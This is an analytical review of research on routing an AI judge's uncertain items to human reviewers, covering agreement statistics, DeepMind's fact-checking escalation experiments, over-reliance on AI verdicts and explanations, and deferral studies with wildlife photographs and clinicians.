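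The correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27 on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model scored answers and about zero when it ranked two answers directly. In HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate each answer on five qualities, correlations for the two models ranged from 0.14 to 0.36 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but were about zero on complexity and verbosity. The average spread was similar for all five qualities, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that the judges had become more certain by the time they rated the last two.

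These results are more compatible with those of Jung and colleagues than they first appear. We can use the averages and variances they report to calculate the correlation between a judge leaving a pair unanswered and the share of annotators on the majority side. Its size is about 0.25 if the judges left half the pairs unanswered, and smaller for any other proportion. A correlation that weak can produce a clear difference between the averages of two large groups, but it explains only about 6% of the variation in human agreement. A judge's doubt is therefore a poor guide to whether people will disagree about a particular item.

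Jung and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch from a separate dataset of summaries. An 18-year-old asks online which secured credit card to get, and two summaries of the post each end with a version of that question. Only 60% of annotators preferred the same summary, but Mistral-7B was confident enough to choose one.

The correlations are weak partly because there are so few human labels. The 961 MT-Bench comparisons have about 2.6 human judgments each. Two people with no preference will pick the same answer half the time, which makes many contested comparisons look settled. The correlations would probably be higher with ten or twenty judgments per comparison, though the zero correlations for complexity and verbosity suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation.

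The overlap may be even smaller once researchers control for other reasons why ratings vary. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, reanalyzed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and collected new ones from 17 small judge models. Each summary has a score from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted this model separately to the human and AI ratings:

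log [P(score of c + 1) / P(score of c)] = summary quality − rater severity − severity of the dimension − threshold for c.

The dimension is the quality the rater scores, such as coherence. The model predicts, for example, that a strict rater will give a mediocre summary a low score. The researchers call the average distance between actual and predicted scores "residual hardness". It is high when the summary's quality and the raters' usual strictness don't explain the scores.

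People and AI judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37. For residual hardness, the correlation was 0.18 across whole summaries and only 0.09 across the 6,400 combinations of a summary and a dimension. Cong and colleagues also classified each combination as hard or easy for each group, split at that group's median. Their counts imply that about 53% of the combinations that were hard for the AI judges were also hard for people, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

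All 17 judges are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so some of their difficulty may reflect limited ability more than the text itself. However, the correlation fell to 0.04 when only the seven largest were kept. A more serious limitation is that residual hardness may measure different things in the two groups, since it tracked disagreement more closely among the human raters than among the AI judges. It also differs from a single judge's confidence, which most pipelines use to decide which items to escalate.

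Poor or borderline summaries may get mixed scores from both people and AI judges, and the statistical model's controls can remove part of that overlap. Reviewers still have to score those summaries, so the overlap without controls is more useful to an operator predicting how well reviewers will agree. The overlap with controls is better evidence about whether people and AI judges give mixed scores for the same reasons.

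Cong and colleagues' results suggest that a human reviewer may add more when an AI judge has trouble checking claims against a source than when it has trouble judging how well a text is organized. On consistency, or whether the source article supports the summary's claims, 75% of summaries were hard for the AI judges and 51% were hard for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. Cong and colleagues could partly predict which combinations of summary and question were hard only for AI judges, using features such as length and the number of digits. Given one such combination and one other, their predictor ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

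### Mistakes and differences of opinion

If two reviewers disagree about the delivery example, one of them is wrong, because the shop's policy settles the matter. Other questions may not have a single right answer. In one case that Jung and colleagues' judges left unanswered, annotators compared two summaries of a post whose writer asked what to do about a former boyfriend who had confessed his feelings and then stopped replying. Three quarters of the annotators preferred one summary, and the rest could reasonably have preferred the other.

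Clearer instructions can test whether people disagree because they are careless, since better rules should then help only a little. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a task about whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, adding definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three coders labeled the same texts again, their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, though two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

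This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from an unclear question. But the coders wrote the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so some of the improvement may come from a shared understanding that the written rules don't convey. An alpha of 0.64 also still leaves plenty of disagreement. And we can't use the clearer rule to tell which answer was right under the old one.

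There is evidence of human error too. The crowdworkers agreed less with the three PhD students than most of the models did, even on tasks where the students were fairly consistent with each other. The crowdworkers and students had the same instructions, so unclear wording can't fully explain the gap. Inattention is a plausible cause, although the students may also have shared assumptions from their training.

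If raters make independent mistakes around a common value, the median of several ratings should be closer to that value than one rating is. On the commit messages with the most contested "why" scores, two individual raters agreed with an alpha of about 0.40, while a single rater's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57. The higher agreement with the median fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with differences of taste that cluster around a typical view, so agreement figures alone can't separate the two. He and colleagues argue that there may be no single true rating for subjective qualities, such as how concise a summary is.

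Unanimous votes can also hide mistakes. Jung and colleagues show two answers to the question "Who is Nicola Tesla?" One reads "A great electrical engineer". Every annotator preferred the other, longer answer, even though it calls Tesla "she" throughout. They may have valued the extra detail, but a reviewer checking facts should have caught the error. Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure how accurate people are on items that split their votes.

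The reason for low agreement affects how much an operator can learn from one reviewer's label. Suppose first that every pair in Jung and colleagues' data has a right answer and three annotators, whose errors are independent. With agreement rates of 80% and 63%, the earlier formula for two independent reviewers, a² + (1 − a)², gives an accuracy a of about 89% on the answered pairs and 75% on the unanswered ones. These are upper estimates if some pairs are harder than others. One reviewer would then be wrong on at least a quarter of the unanswered pairs. More votes would help on any pair that most people tend to get right.

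If there is no right answer, the reviewer's accuracy can't be measured. The label is one person's opinion, and it would go against the majority of the panel on about 18% of the unanswered pairs, compared with 10% of the others. More votes would give a better estimate of what most people prefer, which is useful if the aim is to please most users, but they would not show that the minority is wrong. If the operator wants every item to follow a particular standard, someone has to choose that standard and write it down before reviewers can apply it.

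Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to report results when clearer rules no longer settle the remaining disagreements. They count every ambiguous item first as "no" and then as "yes", which gives a lower and an upper limit. For example, if 150 of 1,000 chatbot answers are ambiguous and 600 of the other 850 are acceptable, the share of acceptable answers is between 60% and 75%. The method assumes that the labels on the other 850 are correct.

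Disagreement among several models can give a first estimate of how many items are ambiguous, which reviewers then correct by checking a random sample instead of every item. If reviewers miss ambiguous items, the range of possible scores for a chatbot will be too narrow. If the ranges for two chatbots overlap, the operator can't rank them without first deciding how to count the ambiguous answers.

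## Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Factual claims usually have a right answer, so fact-checking tests reviewers' accuracy more directly than choosing between chatbot answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI judge and crowdworkers check the same sentences. They then varied what the crowdworkers saw for sentences the judge was unsure about, and later repeated the work with more practised people. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains why the lab studies such combinations: people and AI may have different strengths, but a person who sees a persuasive AI explanation might always defer to it.

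### The sentences, the judge and the reviewers

The test set has 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three raters with training in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference label. The researchers dropped a sentence if any rater thought it needed no checking.

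The researchers made the judge by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. The judge splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, selects word-for-word quotes from the results, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the judge's label, and its share of the remaining outputs became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs say "accurate" and 13 say "inaccurate", the label is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't be lower than 0.5. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

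The reviewers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers selected them for general competence, not skill at fact-checking, and gave them a short tutorial and a quiz. Reviewers could search the web. If they called a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", the researchers counted that as rating it inaccurate. If they said they couldn't assess it, the researchers counted that as a wrong answer.

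### What escalation added

In the first wave, 475 people labeled the full set of sentences blind, without any AI help, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Because the set included both sentences the AI judge was confident about and sentences it was unsure about, reviewers had no reason to think that any given sentence was a hard case.

The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. The researchers tried different confidence thresholds and settled on 0.62, which escalates 280 sentences. The table's accuracies on kept items can be calculated from its other two rows.

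| | Sentences | Judge | Majority of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Kept | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Escalated | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People did find the escalated sentences harder, but their accuracy was only 11 percentage points lower than on the kept ones, while the judge's was 32 points lower. (An appendix to the paper gives the reviewers' overall accuracy as 84.7%. That would make their drop about 16 points and leave the escalated row unchanged.)

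Final accuracy was 89.3% with the reviewers' majority vote on the 280 escalated sentences and the judge's labels on the rest. This was a statistically significant improvement over the judge alone, which scored 87.7% (p = 0.012). The formula for the change in accuracy, e(h − j), gives the same 1.6-point gain. The escalation rate is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) is 1.6.

The reviewers got about 200 of the 280 sentences right, and the judge got about 169. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the pipeline used roughly 50 human ratings for each additional correct label.

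Overall accuracy was a poor guide to this gain. People scored 80.6% and the judge 87.7%, and someone who saw only those figures might have decided against human review. If they had instead assumed that people would be 80.6% accurate on the escalated sentences too, they would have expected a gain of 2.9 points, almost twice the real one.

The judge made about 236 errors, 125 of them on sentences it kept. Perfect reviewers would therefore have raised final accuracy to 93.5%, so the first wave achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain.

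### Showing reviewers the judge's work

The judge's output contains search results and quotations as well as a verdict, and some of this might help a reviewer even when the verdict is wrong. For the second wave, the researchers divided reviewers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the judge's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

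Two of the nine groups saw no conclusions from the judge. One saw the judge's searches and their results, and the other also saw the quotes the judge had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs that supported opposite verdicts.

On the 280 escalated sentences, individual reviewers without help were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with quotes raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate. The other six displays produced small increases that could easily be due to chance.

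These averages combine large effects in opposite directions, which appear when the sentences are split by whether the judge was right. The table shows this split for three of the groups. Its last two columns, calculated from the accuracies, give the expected numbers if one average reviewer labeled all 280 sentences.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where the judge was right | Accuracy where the judge was wrong | Corrections | Introduced errors |
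|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 71 | 35 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 50 | 24 |

Quotes helped mainly by reducing the number of errors reviewers introduced, and barely changed the number of corrections. They seem to have been better at convincing reviewers that a correct label was correct than at exposing mistakes. This is still useful, since the judge was right on 60.5% of the sentences it escalated.

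Adding reasoning and verdicts further reduced the errors reviewers introduced, but they also made about 20 fewer corrections than with quotes alone. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly different from that of reviewers without help. The 45% in the table also comes from this overall figure. Reviewers who saw the verdicts missed more than half of the judge's mistakes, but an operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the verdicts were harmless.

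Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as reviewers doing worse with help than without it on sentences the judge got wrong. They found it in all three groups that saw the judge's verdict with a confidence score, with evidence and reasoning, or with both. Reviewers who saw only the verdict were also less accurate on these sentences, but the difference wasn't significant. Search results alone and the debate made no clear difference to accuracy, whether the judge was right or wrong, perhaps because reviewers ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the judge to argue both sides.

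Reviewers spent more time per sentence on average with every display than when working alone, so those who over-relied on the judge were not simply clicking to confirm its answer. Some may have read the judge's argument and found it convincing, and a reminder to slow down would not necessarily fix that.

In a further test, reviewers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them even when the researchers offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their labels right. Without AI help, accuracy on the judge's mistakes rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Quotes no longer gave bonus-eligible reviewers a significant advantage over working alone (72.4% against 68.9%).

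The evidence against showing verdicts with reasoning is stronger than the evidence for showing quotes. The drop in accuracy on cases the judge got wrong was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quotes had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Quotes were significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with a confidence score.

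Sorting sentences by the judge's final verdict is also a problem, because a judge can find the right source and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Reviewers who do well on such a sentence may be correctly relying on the judge's search. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that checking the quality of each piece of evidence would have measured over-reliance better.

### Explanations and retrieved passages

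An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a weaker model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The 200 claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. The workers were in five groups, and each person checked 20 claims. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, the third an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with a verdict, the fourth both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

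People judged claims with almost the same overall accuracy whether they saw explanations (74%) or retrieved passages (73%), compared with 59% when they saw the claim alone. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But the two kinds of help had very different effects when ChatGPT was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
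|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Many said that it looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Showing people arguments for both sides prevented most of the over-reliance but lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, in part because ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for a false claim. In one example, it invented a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings to make the claim fit.

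These figures help explain why the best display for escalated items may not be the best for all items. Compared with passages, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 where it was wrong. If j is the share of items the AI gets right, explanations are better overall only if

8j > 19(1 − j),

which means that j has to be above about 70%. The same calculation for the DeepMind reviewers, with quotes in place of passages and the display with reasoning and verdicts in place of the explanation, gives about 74%.

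ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so explanations could do about as well as quotes. DeepMind's judge was right on only 60.5% of the escalated sentences, where quotes did better. An operator who tests displays on a random sample could therefore choose one that is worse for the items people actually review. The two break-even points are rough because Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group and the calculation assumes that a display has the same effects however often the AI is wrong.

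The DeepMind reviewers who saw the judge's verdict and reasoning over-relied on the judge even though they also had the quoted evidence in front of them. When Si and colleagues gave people passages, adding an explanation lowered accuracy on ChatGPT's mistakes from 54% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to chatbot answers reduced over-reliance on wrong answers, though the comparison was with answers that had no sources.

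People can follow a wrong verdict even after opening the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and people named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. They still used the AI's verdict in 35.7% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 73.4% where it was right. Adding a written explanation made no significant difference. The alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", so the remaining 64.3% are not all corrections. The study had no group without a verdict, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

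### Majority votes and practice

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test of the display with search results and quotes, using 264 people. Individual reviewers were right on 75.1% of the escalated sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. This brought final accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted reviewers voted in the first wave and 87.7% for the judge alone.

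Voting helped a great deal, although five reviewers with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 90%. It is unclear how much of the two-point improvement over the first wave came from the quotes, because anyone who had taken part before could join the new run, and many of these reviewers may have been more experienced than those in the first wave. A fair test would compare reviewers with similar experience working at the same time, some with help and some without.

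The third wave provides that comparison. It drew on the same pool of reviewers, who by then had more practice at this task and at similar ones for other teams. Its four groups averaged 471 people each. Without help, individual reviewers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the escalated sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Practice thus raised accuracy about as much as quotes had for less experienced reviewers.

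The quotes did not measurably improve practised reviewers' accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced it. The table shows results for three of the groups on the escalated sentences, and the final accuracy when the majority vote replaces the judge's label. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported final accuracies.

| What practised reviewers saw | One reviewer | Majority vote | Final accuracy |
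|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 74.1% | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | about 76% | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Full output with verdict and confidence | 70.0% | about 69% | 88.9% |

The drop from 74.1% to 70.0% for a single reviewer was significant (p = 0.004). A fourth group saw the full output without the confidence score. Its final accuracy was 89.3%, and its reviewers did not differ significantly from those without help.

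Majority voting raised accuracy by about four points in the first two rows of the table. It did not raise accuracy in the third row, probably because reviewers who saw the same verdict tended to make the same mistakes.

Practice and extra votes may account for much of the earlier improvement to 91.3%. In that run, individual reviewers with quotes were right on 75.1% of the escalated sentences, only one percentage point more than practised reviewers without quotes. The third wave also had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, so its majority votes were less able to correct individual mistakes.

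The researchers checked whether a different threshold would make AI help worthwhile again. The best thresholds in the third wave were all between 0.62 and 0.72, whatever reviewers saw. The best result with quotes was 90.7%, compared with 90.4% without help. The researchers also tried showing quotes for the least certain sentences and the full output for those with medium confidence, but this was no better than using one display throughout.

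Jain and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to practice and conclude that assistance has to change as reviewers improve. This is plausible, but they compare group averages rather than following the same reviewers over time. If weaker reviewers were more likely to leave the pool, average accuracy would have risen even if nobody had improved. Either way, a display that helped one group of reviewers can be useless or harmful for the next, so an operator has to retest it as the workforce changes.

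Escalation still helped in every group. Even the reviewers who saw the full output were more accurate than the judge on the escalated sentences (70.0% versus 60.5%).

### Threshold, reference labels and newer judges

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Picking the best of many thresholds favors one that happens to suit the sample, which can make the gain look larger than it would be on new sentences. The effect is probably modest, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the judge alone. The third wave is only a partial check, because the researchers collected new human ratings but reused the sentences and the judge's labels.

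Later tests that set escalation rules on data separate from the test items found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge on eight datasets, including fact-checking, difficult science questions and deception detection. They set the escalation thresholds on 40% of the items and measured accuracy on the rest. Human review raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Shi and colleagues also found that choosing between human and AI answers added little on average across several tasks.

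The difference arose mainly because the DeepMind result depended on a group of items that were hard for the judge but much easier for people. The separate test data mattered less. Confidence scores don't always pick out such a group. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority of reviewers trailed the judge by 19 points overall. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unaided people were right only 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy.

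The reference labels are also uncertain because they came from people. Jain and colleagues checked some of them by hand and found them very accurate, but a few mistakes could change the comparison on the escalated sentences. The reviewers led the judge by about 30 sentences. Where the two disagree, correcting a label that wrongly favors the reviewers takes one point from them and gives one to the judge. Correcting about 15 such labels, or 5% of the escalated set, would therefore erase the lead if no mistakes went the other way. The labels could favor the reviewers in this way because crowdworkers and trained raters who search the same web may be misled by the same pages.

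Even specialists can be unreliable on hard factual claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked experts with PhD-level knowledge to check AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the sentences. Without help, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, agreement among the expert evaluators who verified claims was only 0.39 (Krippendorff's alpha). Claims in research reports can take hours to check and are harder than most sentences in a chatbot's answer, so these figures don't give an error rate for DeepMind's labels, but they suggest caution about the sentences on which a judge's own runs split almost evenly.

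Huang and colleagues also measured how much faulty or ambiguous labels can distort an AI fact-checker's score. When they rechecked the cases where their own system disagreed with an existing benchmark, the system's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Because they rechecked only disagreements, the estimate could not fall.

The reviewers were also crowdworkers with little training for the task, which limits the result. Professional fact-checkers might have corrected more of the judge's errors, but the experiments can't measure this because trained raters supplied the reference labels and would be scored against their own answers.

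The judge is also old by current standards. Its design drew on SAFE, an earlier system that checks claims against search results. SAFE with GPT-4.1 was right on 55.9% of claims in a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built from research reports. Their system, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was right on 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5.

A better judge may be no more accurate on the items it escalates. If its confidence is the share of runs that agree, and the scores are well calibrated, it will be right on roughly 50% to 62% of the items with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.62, however good it is overall. A better judge would mainly have fewer items in that range. People would then have less to review, and they could still raise accuracy if they were right on more than about 60% of those items. The DeepMind reviewers did better than that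 on sentences where a model from 2024 had low confidence, but the sentences where a stronger model still has low confidence may be harder for people too.

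## Telling reviewers that the AI has deferred: wildlife photographs and hospital patients

Unlike many reviewers in working pipelines, those in the first wave of the Google DeepMind experiment didn't know which sentences the judge was unsure about. People who forecast final accuracy usually assume that knowing this makes no difference.

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with members of the public who looked for animals in photographs. They were better at spotting animals when they knew the AI had deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested it with clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients. When they knew the AI had deferred, these clinicians missed more treatments than they had without any AI.

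### Photographs from the Serengeti

The photographs come from cameras that take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten are empty, because wind or heat can set off the camera. An AI classifier scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal, and the system defers when the score falls within a middle range.

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people through Prolific and gave them ten practice photographs with AI predictions, one of which was wrong. Each person then judged 80 photographs on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The participants didn't know that the classifier had deferred on all 80.

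Each person saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message about the AI, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), or both the note and the prediction. Different people saw the same photograph under different conditions, so the results don't depend on which photographs were harder. The researchers chose the photographs so that half contained animals and the classifier was right on exactly half.

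The table shows how often people were right. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

| What people saw | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% | about 66% | about 51% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% | about 73% | about 51% |
| Prediction only | about 57% | about 71% | 41.9% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% | about 67% | about 51% |

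The deferral message on its own raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (p < 0.001). Predictions lowered accuracy, from 60.2% across the two conditions without predictions to 57.8% across the two with them (p = 0.003).

The deferral message seems to have helped only on photographs that the classifier had right. People introduced fewer errors on those, but they were still guessing on the classifier's mistakes and corrected no more of them. This breakdown is approximate because, for the classifier's mistakes, Bondi and colleagues report only an average of 50.6% across the three conditions other than "prediction only", and the table assumes that each of the three was close to it.

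The researchers attribute the benefit to people taking the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrating harder. They didn't record how long people spent on each photograph, so they couldn't check this. If they are right, some of the classifier's mistakes may have been on photographs where no amount of attention would help, such as those with a few animals on the horizon.

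The benefit might also be smaller in a real queue. Only half the photographs in the experiment carried the deferral message, so the message made them stand out. If reviewers see the same message on every item, they may stop noticing it. The experiment also didn't test people working entirely without AI, because those who saw a photograph with no message had already seen predictions and deferrals on others.

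### Following a prediction when unsure

When people saw only a prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Compared with no message, predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the classifier was wrong.

Most of this difference arises because the same photographs were hard for both people and the classifier. Where the classifier was right, about 66% of people's unaided answers were also right, so a prediction could improve only the other 34%. Where the classifier was wrong, about 51% of unaided answers were right, and a prediction could spoil any of them. The 5.1-point gain is 15% of the answers that a right prediction could improve, and the 8.7-point loss is 17% of those that a wrong one could spoil. People therefore followed wrong predictions about as readily as right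 ones, but wrong predictions could spoil a larger share of answers than right ones could improve.

People were also more likely to follow the classifier when they were less confident. For each photograph, Bondi and colleagues measured "conformity", the increase in the share of people who agreed with the classifier once they could see its prediction. The average increase was 8 percentage points, but it was 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their judgment and 4.5 when they had high confidence (p = 0.014). People who are only guessing on the photographs the classifier gets wrong are probably less confident about them, and so more likely to follow its mistakes. The researchers did not report confidence separately for those photographs, and the similar rates of 15% and 17% suggest that any extra effect was small.

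*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured more directly how often people changed their minds. Participants answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw the AI's answer. The two answers differed in 206 cases, from 27 people. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. They looked for it only after collecting the data, and the sample is small, but the result agrees with the one for photographs.

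If people conform more when they are unsure, an AI judge's verdict will influence reviewers more on a queue of hard items than on a random sample. An operator who tests a review screen on ordinary items could therefore underestimate how often reviewers will copy the verdict.

Telling people about the deferral appears to have counteracted the effect of the prediction. When they saw both, their accuracy on the classifier's mistakes returned to about 51%, but they lost the benefit of its correct predictions and did about as well overall as people who saw no message. If a review screen has to show the verdict, these results favor also showing that the AI was unsure, but people did better still when they saw only that it had deferred.

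How much the predictions harm reviewers' accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. With the effects measured here, showing a prediction without the deferral message would raise accuracy only if the classifier were right on more than about 63% of the photographs. It was right on 50% of those in the experiment and on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. At the more realistic 57.7%, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

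### Why the volunteers scored 96.1%

The Serengeti photographs already had labels from volunteers, which Bondi and colleagues used to plan the system. In these planning data, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the classifier 97.2%. A system that always chose correctly between the two would have reached 99.4%. Human accuracy on deferred items was far lower, at 58.4%, but comparing it with these figures is unfair for several reasons.

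The volunteers' figure covers easy photographs as well as hard ones, while the experiment used only photographs that the classifier had deferred. The classifier had misclassified half of the photographs in the experiment, compared with 42% of all deferred photographs. Reweighting the results to match the 42% share changes them little, giving an accuracy of about 60% with no message and 64% with the deferral message.

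The volunteers had chosen to take part in a wildlife project, while the experiment's participants were paid recruits with a few minutes of training. Volunteers also sometimes had more information. The cameras often took three pictures in quick succession, and volunteers labeled some of these as a group, while participants judged single photographs. An animal that is almost invisible in one picture may be obvious when it moves in the next.

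Labeling pictures in groups can also make the reference label wrong. If an animal walks out of view before the third picture, that picture may still carry the label "animal". The researchers found three such mistakes in a random sample of 400 training photographs labeled as containing animals. The rate could be higher among deferred photographs, because an empty picture labeled "animal" is likely to count as an error by the classifier. A participant who correctly sees no animal would also be marked wrong, so the participant and the classifier would seem to share a weakness they don't have.

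The experiment didn't measure how much accuracy people lose on deferred items. That would require the same people to label both deferred photographs and a random sample under the same conditions. The findings about the messages don't depend on this comparison, since every participant saw all four messages.

The reweighted figures give a rough idea of what review would add in practice. With no message, people would be about 2 points more accurate than the classifier on the 1,300 deferred photographs, which is about 25 extra correct labels. With the one-line deferral message, they would be about 6 points more accurate than the classifier, or nearly 80 extra correct labels, so most of the gain from human review would depend on showing the message.

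### Patients who struggle to breathe

Jabbour and colleagues studied a task with more than one answer per case. They asked 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of these or none.

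Clinicians read each patient's history, examination findings and test results, and looked at a chest X-ray. They then rated how likely each of the three conditions was and chose treatments. The right treatment was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians independently reviewed each patient's medical record to provide the reference diagnoses.

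Each clinician assessed nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers replaced some with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to pass a check that they understood a deferral as the absence of an opinion, not a sign that the patient was healthy.

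When the AI deferred and showed no score, clinicians were in a similar position to reviewers of escalated items. But this isn't quite an escalation pipeline, because clinicians also made the decision when the AI did show a score.

The researchers decided which scores to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses, not by using the model's confidence. The model made 135 predictions about 45 patients. The researchers withheld 28 predictions, of which about 10% were right, and showed the other 107, of which 91% were right. This let them study clinicians' reactions without first building a good deferral rule.

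An actual pipeline can't select items this well because it doesn't have the right answers. The model is right on only 10% of the withheld items, so almost any reviewer would do better, and the experiment is weak evidence about how much escalation would raise accuracy. It is better evidence about how people respond to being told that the AI has deferred.

The table shows results for the conditions with withheld predictions. An unneeded treatment is one given for a condition the patient doesn't have, and a missed treatment is one not given for a condition the patient does have. The diagnosis rows use the same definitions.

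| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, deferral announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points (p < 0.01). Withholding them recovered less than half of this loss, leaving accuracy at 55% rather than 62%. That difference was not statistically significant, but neither figure is much higher than the 53.5% that always giving the more common answer would have achieved on these conditions.

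Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of errors reviewers made. Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but missed treatments stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI (p < 0.05). Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, though that difference could be due to chance.

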